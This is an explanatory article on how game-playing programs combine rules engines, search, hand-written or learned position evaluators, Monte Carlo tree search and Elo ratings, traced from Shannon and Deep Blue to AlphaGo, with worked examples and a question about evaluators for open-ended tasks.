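# Search, simulators and scoring engines in game-playing AI, and whether comparable evaluators can be built for open-ended work

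## The parts of a game-playing program

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. Many modern ones combine a neural network with driver code. The network is a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers are set during training. The driver code, which programmers write by hand, applies the moves, searches through possible continuations, scores the results and records the data from which the network learns. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, follows this pattern.

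Such networks often learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Nobody has to label the right move in each position, but something has to produce the reward. In a board game, a few lines of driver code can do this because the rules determine who has won. For proofs, software, engineering designs and essays, somebody has to build a substitute, and how good it can be varies greatly between these kinds of work.

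### What a game engine supplies

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show every part. Two players take turns to mark a square on a three-by-three grid, and whoever first fills a row, column or diagonal wins. Suppose each player has moved twice and X is to move. Counting squares from the top left, X holds 1 and 5, O holds 2 and 9, and the digits mark the empty squares:

```
 X | O | 3
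---+---+---
 4 | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | O
```

The game engine is the part of the driver code that holds the rules. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, give a compact list of what an engine must contain. (Their project trains a language model to write engines. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and can therefore write prose and code.) With the end-of-game test set out on its own line, the list looks like this:

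| Function | What it returns | In the position above |
|---|---|---|
| Current player | Whose turn it is | X |
| Legal moves | Every move the rules allow | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Next state | The position after a given move | After 4: X on 1, 4 and 5, with O to move |
| End of game | Whether play is over | No |
| Final payoff | A number for each player once play is over | None yet; +1 for X and −1 for O if X completes a line |

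Serapio and colleagues also ask for a function that returns what each player can see. This function matters in poker, where some cards are hidden, but adds nothing in noughts and crosses.

The functions for legal moves and the next state make up a simulator, which is code that computes what follows from an action. The payoff function is an outcome scorer, which is code that grades a finished result. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the guide to a library of games and algorithms, defines the same parts mathematically. A history is the sequence of actions since the start of the game, and it is terminal if the game is over. The payoff function u assigns each player a number, but only for terminal histories. It is therefore undefined for the unfinished board above, and any number a program assigns to that board has to come from somewhere else.

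Programmers can test an engine quite thoroughly. Serapio and colleagues run 100 random sequences of moves through each engine. They check that the same move in the same state always leads to the same next state, that an unfinished game always has a legal move, that a finished game has none, and that nothing crashes. An engine could pass these tests and still implement the wrong game, such as one in which holding the four corners wins. So they add about five scripted playthroughs per game to check, for example, that the engine registers a win and rejects an illegal move.

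### Where the policy, the evaluator and the search attach

A policy is a rule or network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. When the engine's legal-moves function returns squares 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, the policy divides its probability among those five. A policy with no knowledge of the game gives each square one fifth. A program could use the policy alone and play the most probable move.

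A position evaluator is a function, written or learned, that estimates how good an unfinished position is. A crude one for noughts and crosses counts the lines X could still complete (those with no O in them) and subtracts the lines O could still complete. In the position above, X has three such lines (4-5-6, 1-4-7 and 3-5-7) and O has two (3-6-9 and 7-8-9), so the estimate is +1 for X. Applying the same count to the boards after each of X's five possible moves gives +2 for squares 3, 6, 7 and 8, and +1 for square 4.

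That ranking is wrong. Square 4 wins by force, because X then threatens to complete both 4-5-6 and 1-4-7, and O can block only one. Square 7 also wins, with threats on 1-4-7 and 3-5-7. Squares 3, 6 and 8 lead only to a draw if O replies correctly. The line count ranks one winning move last and gives the other the same score as the three drawing moves.

Search can repair the error. A search uses the simulator to try out moves and replies, and applies the evaluator only where it stops looking. The classical method for two-player games is minimax, which assumes that each side will pick the move that is best for itself. Write V(s, d) for the value of position s to the searching player when the search looks d moves ahead, and T(s, a) for the position that follows move a. In the form that Lanctot and colleagues give, the rule has three cases:

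- V(s, 0) is the position evaluator's estimate of s.
- When the searching player is to move, V(s, d) is the largest value of V(T(s, a), d − 1) over the legal moves a.
- When the opponent is to move, V(s, d) is the smallest such value.

If the search reaches a finished game, it uses the payoff instead of an estimate, on a scale where a win outweighs any line count. In the example, looking three moves ahead (X, O, X) is enough to find the winning moves. If X plays square 4 or square 7, X can complete a line on the third move whatever O replies, so the search returns a win for those two squares and no others. The evaluator is as crude as before, but the search now reaches boards where the outcome scorer applies.

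A noughts and crosses program doesn't need an evaluator, because the game has only 255,168 possible sequences of play and a computer can follow them all to the end. Full-size Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, too many for any search to exhaust, so a Go program has to stop partway and rely on estimates. Many programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of minimax. It builds a tree of moves through repeated simulation, visiting the moves that look promising more often. MCTS also uses the same few engine functions, and Serapio and colleagues point out that it can run on a new engine without training, as long as the engine implements the rules correctly.

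### Reward and self-play

Reinforcement learning runs these parts in a loop, playing games and training on the results. In most OpenSpiel games the reward is zero until the last move, when the payoff arrives, so a player of noughts and crosses may make five moves and receive a single number for all of them. The driver code can store that number with each position of the game, recording, for example, that X went on to win from there. These records can train a position evaluator to predict results, and the same result can be used to make the policy more likely to choose the winning side's moves.

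The learner also needs an opponent, whose policy affects the learner's expected payoff as much as the learner's own policy does. Game-playing programs usually train by self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. The opponent can get stronger as the learner does, and the payoff function labels every game with almost no effort. Self-play uses no human examples, though every step relies on rules that people wrote.

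### Scoring, estimating and comparing

In game-playing AI, "evaluation" can mean scoring a finished game, estimating the outcome of an unfinished one, or comparing two players over many games.

In board games, scoring a finished game is exact because the rules define what counts as a win, such as a full row of Xs in noughts and crosses. In a game that small, a complete search can also find the exact value of an unfinished position. In games too large to search completely, programs can only estimate that value.

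Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, encountered this difference when they had a language model write both engines and position evaluators. They could test an engine against recorded games, one move at a time, and return each failure to the model for repair. For the evaluators there was "no ground truth to compare to", so they generated several, entered them in a tournament and kept the best. This is a sensible approach, but a tournament compares players, and its result is also an estimate.

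The usual scale for comparing players is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and only the differences between numbers mean anything. If A and B are the two players' ratings, the formula, which *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) sets out in its survey of rating methods, predicts that the first player will score

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

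Equal ratings give p = 0.5. A 200-point advantage gives 0.76, or about a 75% chance of winning, and a 400-point advantage gives 0.91. Strictly, p is an expected score that counts a draw as half a win. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations. Its conversion table gives 0.75 for gaps of 189 to 197 points and 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206.

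After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to their actual score minus their expected score. FIDE normally multiplies this difference by 20 for an established player rated below 2400. If such a player beats someone rated 200 points higher, their expected score was 0.24, so they gain 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points.

An Elo difference can be wrong because the players have not played each other enough. In *Why you play many games when testing*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Grant posted the running result of a test between two versions of a chess engine. After 4,688 games, the new version had 858 wins, 915 losses and 2,915 draws. The Elo difference was −4.22 ± 6.11, so even that many games were not enough to tell which version was stronger. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish therefore treat each proposed change as a hypothesis to test. Stockfish's *Fishtest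 Mathematics* describes a sequential procedure designed to reach a verdict in as few games as possible. It counts results in pairs of games because this gives more information than counting individual wins, draws and losses.

More games cannot fix every problem with Elo, which assumes that one number per player captures strength. The clearest example is three players related like rock, paper and scissors, where each beats one and loses to another, because no single list of ratings can represent those results. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the statistical model behind the assumption on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and Scrabble, and could reject it on all eight. Yet Elo and its close relatives often predicted the next result better than more elaborate systems did. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to how few recorded games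 most players have, which can leave a more flexible model with too little data to outperform a simple one.

A rating also depends on the opponents used to produce it. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates programs in 12 games against a frozen set of opponents, and cautions that ranking first does not show that a program plays optimally or would beat the human leader head-to-head. The programs received these ratings as feedback while they were being improved, so the final ratings do not measure play against unfamiliar opponents.

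### What could take the place of the rules

Elo ratings are calculated from the results of contests, however those results are decided. Chatbot Arena uses the same kind of rating to rank language models, so its table looks like a chess ranking. But its results come from people's preferences between the models' answers rather than from a fixed rule such as checkmate.

Other parts of a game-playing program are harder to transfer to open-ended work. Changes to the shape of a bridge bracket (a metal part that carries load between two pieces of a bridge) can serve as moves, and a physical simulator can compute the strain in the loaded part. To turn that strain into a score, engineers still have to decide how to trade off weight, cost and safety margin, and whether the simulated load resembles real traffic and wind. Essays are harder still, because any next word is a legal move, no rule marks when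 the essay is finished, and no engine computes its effect on a reader.

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that apply neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search outside games, says the role of self-play there is "not obvious" because many of the problems have only one player. One workaround is to reward a program for doing better than an earlier version of itself, but this still requires a way to score both attempts. The review also found many papers that claim to use self-play even though no policy in them plays against another version of itself.

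The rules of Go specify how to score a finished game. Tasks without such a rule need an external evaluator, which is a judge outside the model being trained. It could be a proof checker, a test suite, a physical simulation, a panel of people or a separate model. What could score the bracket or the essay, and how inaccurate could that evaluator be before training against it did more harm than good?

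## Hand-written evaluation functions and random playouts

Chess programmers have worked with inaccurate evaluators from the beginning. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that chess allows about 10^120 sequences of play. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed that a program search a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions it reaches.

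The estimate is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is anything a program can count or detect on the board. Each feature adds w(x − y) to the score, where x is White's count of that feature, y is Black's and w is the feature's weight. Shannon's example used these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
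| Legal move available | 0.1 |

A positive total favours White. The negative weight penalises three kinds of weak pawn, including doubled pawns, which share a file (column) with another pawn of the same colour. The king's weight is larger than all the other terms together, so no other gain can make up for losing it. Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates.

### How search corrects a crude evaluation

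Suppose a program uses only the material terms and the penalty for doubled pawns, counting one doubled pawn for each extra pawn on a file. In the position below, capitals are White's pieces, lower-case letters are Black's, and White is to move.

```
8  r . . r . . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . n . .
5  Q . . . . . B .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . P
2  P P . . . P P .
1  . . . . . . K .
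   a b c d e f g h
```

Leaving out the kings, each side has 17 points of material. Neither has doubled pawns, so the score is 0. Here are four of White's moves:

| White's move | Score after the move | Black's best reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook on d8 | +5 | Rook takes queen | −4 |
| Bishop takes knight on f6 | +3 | Pawn takes bishop | +0.5 |
| Queen takes pawn on a7 | +1 | Rook takes queen | −8 |
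| King to h2 | 0 | No capture available | 0 |

A program that looks one move ahead takes the rook and loses its queen. With the same weights, minimax looking two moves ahead chooses the bishop exchange. Material is level after the exchange, and the extra half point comes from Black's pawns on f6 and f7, which now share a file. Without the pawn term, the exchange would tie with the king move.

The one-move scores are so far off because the program evaluates the position halfway through an exchange. Shannon warned that such an evaluation function works only in "relatively quiescent positions". Later programs therefore continue the search through captures before they evaluate, a technique called quiescence search.

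Minimax examines every line of play to its chosen depth. Alpha-beta search returns the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has already examined the bishop exchange, which guarantees White +0.5 at this depth. It then tries taking the a7 pawn and finds the reply that wins White's queen, for a score of −8. Black can already hold White to less than +0.5, so the program drops the move without examining Black's other replies. In general, the search tracks alpha, the best score the searching side can already guarantee, and beta, the lowest score to which the opponent can already hold it. The search abandons a position when alpha reaches or exceeds beta.

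Alpha-beta saves more work when it tries good moves early. If every position has 30 legal moves, minimax looking four moves ahead evaluates 810,000 final positions. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering evaluates only 1,799.

### Choosing the weights

Shannon also suggested a second program that would adjust the weights according to the results of games, but thought the methods then available impractical. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, got a related idea to work for draughts (checkers) in the 1950s. His program compared the evaluator's score for a position with the score returned by a search from that position, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. This comparison didn't use the result of the game, so the scores could have converged on numbers unrelated to winning. To discourage this, Samuel fixed the weight on having more pieces than the opponent.

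The developers of Deep Thought, a chess machine built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, used human games instead. Its evaluation function had roughly 100 adjustable weights, which they first set by hand. They then took 868 grandmaster games and kept the positions in which the eventual winner was to move, leaving out the openings. For each position, the machine scored every legal move with a search three moves deep. A tuning program adjusted the weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, so that the grandmaster's move would score higher than the alternatives.

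The developers found that the weights that agreed most with grandmasters' moves did not produce the strongest player. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting, but agreement typically peaked only after 20 to 30. As the fitting went on, the scores of good and bad moves also drew closer together, and the developers had to add a correction to keep them apart.

### Deep Blue

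Several of Deep Thought's developers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the 1997 machine, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and run the last few levels of the search. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second. A three-minute search covered every line to an average depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and followed forcing lines much further.

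Between the two matches, the team enlarged the evaluation function from around 6,400 features to over 8,000. They added several of the new features to address specific problems in the 1996 games against Kasparov and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They judged the search good enough, so they spent most of their time designing, testing and tuning the evaluator.

The treatment of rooks gives an idea of the detail. For each file, the chip looked up a value in a table with 192 entries for each colour. The entry depended on:

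- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file
- what blocked or guarded the file
- whether the rook's own side had a pawn there
- how many rooks had a clear view along the file
- how close the file was to the centre

The chip also made an exception for a pawn that might soon leave its file by capturing. It gave a rook behind such a pawn about half the bonus for an open file. Campbell and colleagues describe this exception as critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

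The Deep Blue team set most of the weights by hand. Using an automatic tool, they found that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and they raised those weights before the rematch. Deep Blue did have exact results for some unfinished positions, from databases that covered every position with five or fewer pieces and recorded whether a given side would lose with best play. These databases played no critical part in the matches against Kasparov.

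Hsu explains in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* why the evaluator needed so many terms. In serious matches, grandmasters learn from a computer's mistakes and exploit its weaknesses repeatedly. The plan was therefore to include every evaluation term found in chess books and then add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. This worked, but it required people who could recognise each weakness and describe it as a pattern on the board.

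### Why the method failed in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid and remove enemy stones they have completely surrounded. When both players pass, whoever controls more of the board wins.

A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess, and a game lasts around 150 moves, compared with about 80. Looking four moves ahead without pruning means evaluating about 3.9 billion positions in Go, compared with 810,000 in chess.

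Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that Go's size is only part of what makes it hard for computers. On a 9-by-9 board, Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves in each, but chess methods had still failed to produce a program that could beat experienced players. One of the main difficulties was writing an accurate evaluator.

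Go has no equivalent of material in chess. All stones are identical, and a player who captures a large group may have wasted several moves on stones that neither side needed. The outcome depends on which groups will survive, which a fight many moves long may decide. The search also cannot continue until the position is quiet, because most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available.

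The free program GNU Go was a long effort to write Go knowledge by hand. According to its manual, it first finds sets of directly connected stones, called worms, and works out which can be captured. It combines worms into dragons when the opponent cannot separate them, then estimates which dragons will live and how much territory each side controls. Modules for openings, capturing races, endgames and standard patterns propose moves. Finally, the program values each move mainly by the territory it gains, with many hand-written adjustments.

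Many of these judgements depend on fixed thresholds. For example, GNU Go counts a dragon as alive if it belongs to a loosely controlled area of size 25, and analyses dragons in smaller areas further. The program runs many small searches to settle local fights, but doesn't search over the whole board. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay on the history of computer Go, puts GNU Go at about the 25th percentile of casual players. The essay attributes many of the program's faults, such as spending moves to secure groups that were already almost certain to live, to all-or-nothing judgements.

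### Averaging random games

Go programmers found a way to evaluate positions without describing what makes them good. Starting from the position, the program plays both sides with random or nearly random moves until the game ends, then applies the ordinary scoring rule. Each simulated game is called a rollout, or playout. The average score over many playouts estimates the position's value, so an exact rule for scoring finished games can be used to evaluate unfinished ones. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a quantity from random samples.

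Suppose ten playouts from a position end with these margins for Black, in points:

+12, −3, +5, +8, −10, +1, +7, −2, +15, +4

The average score is +3.7, and Black wins seven of the ten playouts, so Black's estimated chance of winning is 0.7. Every score is exact, but the standard error of that estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so the position could easily be even. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts. Coulom estimates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that a precision of 0.01 takes around 10,000 playouts.

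A chess player that picks its moves at random is so weak that Shannon could usually checkmate it in four or five moves. But when both sides play at random, their mistakes partly cancel out, and the side with the better position tends to win more games.

Researchers had tried Monte Carlo evaluation before 2006, when Coulom combined it with a growing search tree in a program called Crazy Stone. In this method, called Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation begins at the current position, follows moves already in the tree, and then plays random moves to the end of the game. The program uses the result to update the statistics of every stored position the simulation passed through. As the statistics accumulate, later simulations choose the promising moves more often.

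The search has to divide its playouts between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. Crazy Stone originally did this by estimating the probability that each move was better than the current best one. A simpler rule, which Coulom gives in the later slides, is to choose the move with the largest value of

W/N + c√(log t / N)

where W is the number of playouts won after the move, N is the number played after it, t is the total for all moves, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 9 of 15 playouts, move B has won 2 of 5, and c is 1. With natural logarithms, A gets 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 and B gets 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17. The next playout goes to B, because its lower winning rate rests on only five games.

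The search must also value a position from the results of the moves below it. A plain average is too low because it includes playouts of bad moves. The best move's value is too high because, with few playouts, a move often looks best by luck. Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions, comparing each estimate with the value from a search with twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the average was 3.3 points too low and the maximum 37 points too high. Crazy Stone used a mixture of the two, which was only 1.4 points too low.

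The first results were mixed. Crazy Stone won the 9-by-9 gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad, but in 100-game matches against GNU Go it won only 25% of games with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. GNU Go used about 22 seconds per game. Crazy Stone seemed to improve with more time, but 100 games at each setting are too few to be sure. Later versions of the method did much better, and *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* puts the Monte Carlo programs at about the 90th percentile of casual players.

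### Why biased playouts mislead

More playouts reduce random error but not systematic error. Their average estimates how the game would end if both sides' moves were chosen as they are in the playouts, which can be very different from how good players would finish it.

Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, tested this with 15 positions in which White is winning but needs two groups to survive, as both do under competent play. In random playouts, White often makes a mistake that kills one of them. If each group survives in 60% of playouts, and the fights are independent, both survive in only 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of playouts. The program then estimates Black's chance of winning at 64%, even though Black is losing.

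Huang and Müller raised the number of playouts from 1,000 to 128,000, but the Go program Fuego's estimate of Black's chance was still above 0.3 in all 15 positions. In a 2010 game of this kind against a professional, Fuego's estimate stayed close to 50% for thirty moves after its opponent considered the game decided. When Huang and Müller added stones to make one of the groups completely secure, search could often settle the remaining fight. With two fights going on at once, the necessary lines of play were too long for the search tree, and the programs had to rely on the playouts.

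A tree search can correct bad playouts only as far as the tree reaches. The other remedy is to improve the playouts. Huang and Müller also tested 33 positions involving seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely attack. At their best, four programs with extensive Go knowledge solved 30 to 33 of them, while Fuego, whose playouts contained no knowledge of seki, failed on about half. Programmers had avoided writing an evaluator by hand, but they still had to put Go knowledge into the playouts' moves. AlphaGo later used a learned policy for its rollouts.

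### What became of hand-written evaluation in chess

Hand-written evaluators remained competitive in chess for more than two decades after Deep Blue. Stockfish's developers tuned theirs by testing changes over many thousands of games. In August 2020 they added an alternative evaluator, a neural network design called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) that was developed for shogi, or Japanese chess. Most of a chess position stays the same after a move, so the program recalculates only part of the network and can run it quickly on an ordinary processor.

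Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the developers trained a neural network on evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to moderate depth. As in Samuel's draughts program, the evaluator learned to predict what a search would return. The developers kept alpha-beta search and changed only the function that scored positions. In a 60,000-game test, the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the hand-written function, an advantage of about 93 Elo.

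The developers kept the old evaluator for another three years, partly because they hoped it could supply useful inputs to the network or the search. It did not, and they removed it in July 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) reproduces their explanation. They thought the evaluator was probably the best of its kind, but it took up roughly a quarter of the program's code, and removing it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo. By then, Stockfish used it only in positions where one side was far ahead in material and speed mattered more than accuracy. Stockfish 16.1, the first official release without the old evaluator, instead had a second, smaller network for easily decided positions.

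Stockfish 19, which came out in September 2026, has a single network again. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, another chess program. Human knowledge of chess still affects the evaluator through the choice of inputs. In this version, the developers removed some redundant inputs describing threats and added ones describing pairs of pawns.

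## How AlphaGo joined learned evaluation to tree search

AlphaGo kept the tree search and rollouts of earlier Go programs and added neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

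The program had four main learned parts:

| Part | What it learned from | What it did during a game |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained policy | About 30 million positions from human games | Suggested moves for the search to try |
| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games | Played simulated games to the end |
| Self-play policy | Games against earlier versions of itself | Nothing; it produced training data for the value network |
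| Value network | 30 million positions from self-play games | Estimated the result from an unfinished position |

### Predicting human moves

The human-trained policy learned from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. If p(a|s) is the probability it gives, in position s, to the move a that the human played, training shifts the network's weights, σ, in the direction of

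∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

This makes the human's move more probable. Because of the logarithm, doubling a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts for as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8.

The most accurate version of the network ranked the human's move first in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another research group. Its input included hand-written Go features, such as how many stones a move would capture, but a version that received only the board and the recent moves reached 55.7%.

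The most accurate network was a poor choice for the search. It was larger than the one AlphaGo used in its match, and it averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, so each evaluation took more than eleven times as long. It won 69% of its games against the match network when both played without search, but when Silver and colleagues put it into AlphaGo's search, AlphaGo won only 5% of its games against the match version.

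Speed matters even more in rollouts. The policy network needs about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so a 200-move rollout with it would take 0.6 seconds. The rollout policy needs 2 microseconds, so it is 1,500 times faster, but it predicts only 24.2% of human moves. It has no hidden layers and adds up the weights of the features it detects, then converts the totals into probabilities. Most of these features are small patterns of stones around the candidate move or the previous move. Programmers designed the types of pattern and added a few rules of thumb, and training on human games set the weights. The textbook *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains one of the hand-made features, nakade, a move inside an enclosed space that can decide whether a group of stones survives.

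### Learning from wins and losses

Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, as the developers of Deep Thought had found. The AlphaGo team therefore copied the policy trained on human moves and improved the copy through self-play.

In each game, the current network played a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. Varying the opponent made it less likely that the network would learn to beat only one particular player. The driver code scored the finished game as z = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then shifted the weights, ρ, in the direction of

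z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

for every move the network had played. This is the earlier update multiplied by the result. After a win, all the winner's moves become more probable, including its mistakes, and after a loss even the good moves become less probable. One game is therefore weak evidence about any single move. Over many games, though, good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, and the updates add up in their favour. AlphaGo's policy played about 1.28 million games in a day of this training, which used 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

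The self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained policy. Without any search, it won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

### Training the value network

A policy ranks moves but does not estimate who is ahead. For that, AlphaGo used a value network, which is a learned position evaluator that predicts the final result. Its output is a number between −1 and +1, where +1 means a certain win. The quantity it learns to approximate is

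v(s) = E[z | s, both players follow the self-play policy]

or the average result if the self-play policy played both sides from position s. This can differ from the result with perfect play. Silver and colleagues chose the self-play policy because it was their strongest, and a value network based on it worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the human-trained policy.

DeepMind first tried training AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, giving it each position along with the game's result. The mean squared error, the average of (z − v)² where z is the result and v is the network's prediction, was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones, because the network had memorised the training games. The data set contained more than 29 million positions but only 160,000 results, so each game supplied over 180 positions on average, all with the same result. Consecutive positions differ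 by about one stone, so a network could reduce its training error by recognising which game a position came from, without learning anything that would help with a new game.

The solution was to take only one position from each game. To produce a training example, the program did the following:

1. It picked a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. The human-trained policy played the first U − 1 moves.
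3. The program played one legal move at random.
4. The self-play policy played both sides for the rest of the game.
5. The program stored the position after the random move, together with the final result.

Steps 2 and 3 gave a wide variety of positions. Because the self-play policy made every move after the stored position, the game's result was an unbiased sample of v(s).

Repeating this for 30 million games gave a training error of 0.226 and a test error of 0.234. The test errors of 0.37 and 0.234 come from different kinds of game, so they are not directly comparable. The fall in the gap between training and test error, from 0.18 to 0.008, is better evidence that the method reduced overfitting. The method discarded almost all of every game, but generating games took only computing time.

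Silver and colleagues then compared the value network with rollouts on positions from human expert games. One evaluation by the network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as 100 rollouts with the self-play policy, which took 15,000 times as much computation. That ratio is about as expected, because 100 rollouts of 150 moves each require 15,000 evaluations of a policy network.

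### The four steps of the search

AlphaGo's search builds a tree in which each move has three main statistics. P is its prior probability, which comes from the human-trained policy. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and Q is the average value of the positions they reached. Every simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest Q plus a bonus, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
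2. **Expansion.** When simulations have reached a position often enough (about 40 times in the Fan Hui match), the program adds it to the tree. The human-trained policy supplies P for each legal move there. Until its output arrives, a faster policy provides temporary values.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network gives an estimate, v. The rollout policy also plays the game to its end, and the scoring rule gives a result, z. The program combines them as V = (1 − λ)v + λz. AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, an equal mix.
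4. **Backup.** The program adds 1 to N for each move on the path and includes V in each move's average, Q.

For example, suppose the value network's estimate is 0.6 but the rollout ends in a loss. Then V = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. If a move on the path had 19 visits and a Q of 0.50, its new Q is (19 × 0.50 − 0.2) / 20 = 0.465.

When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, since a high Q may come from a few lucky visits. In the match version, if the most-visited move and the move with the highest Q differed, the program searched for longer.

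The self-play policy was the stronger player, but the human-trained policy worked better in the search. A search gains little from a policy that suggests only one move. Silver and colleagues suggest that the human-trained policy did better because humans choose a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move.

### How the search divides its visits

The selection rule is a version of PUCT, which combines a predictor with the kind of exploration bonus that Crazy Stone's successors used. The idea comes from Rosin, in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*. A multi-armed bandit problem is one in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Rosin considered the case where a predictor suggests good options in advance but may be wrong, so the player still has to explore. In AlphaGo, the program selects the move with the largest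 value of

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and c again controls exploration. The second term is the bonus. It is large for moves that the policy favours and shrinks as the program visits them.

Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits to three moves, so √(ΣN) = 10:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
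| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.50 | 0.90 |

The next simulation tries C, even though C has the lowest prior and the lowest average, which comes from a single evaluation. If the Q values stay the same, C's total falls to 0.735 after this visit and 0.652 after the next. B's total is then 0.651, so C narrowly gets a third visit. C's total then drops to 0.603, and the next simulation tries B.

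In practice, the Q values change with each result. If the first new visit to C returned −0.6, C's Q would fall from 0.40 to −0.10 and its total to 0.235, and the search would visit B next. If it returned +0.8 instead, C's Q would rise to 0.60 and the search would keep exploring C. A would still have by far the most visits, so C would need many good results before AlphaGo played it.

Under the older rule, W/N + c√(log t / N), the bonus for an unvisited move is infinite, so a program has to try every legal move once before concentrating on any, which in Go means about 250 moves at each position. PUCT can ignore most of them. With c = 1, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.01 after 100 visits to the position, and the bonus takes 10,000 visits to reach 0.1. The search can therefore miss a strong move if the policy gives it almost no probability. AlphaGo used c = 5 in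 the Fan Hui match, which makes every bonus five times as large as with c = 1.

A search with few visits also tends to favor moves to which the policy already assigns high probability. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that such searches may produce many training positions but little new information about which moves are good.

### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues tested the parts by removing them. Each version had the same machine and five seconds per move:

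| Policy network | Position evaluation | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Yes | Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Yes | Value network only | 2,177 |
| No | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| No | Value network only | 1,655 |
| No | Rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Yes | None (no search) | 1,517 |

The versions marked "No" still searched, but used the faster policy's probabilities as priors.

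The full program won at least 95% of its games against every other version, including 95% against the one with only rollouts and 99% against the one with only the value network. The value network was still good enough to replace rollouts, since the version without them was stronger than Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, which had a rating of 1,929.

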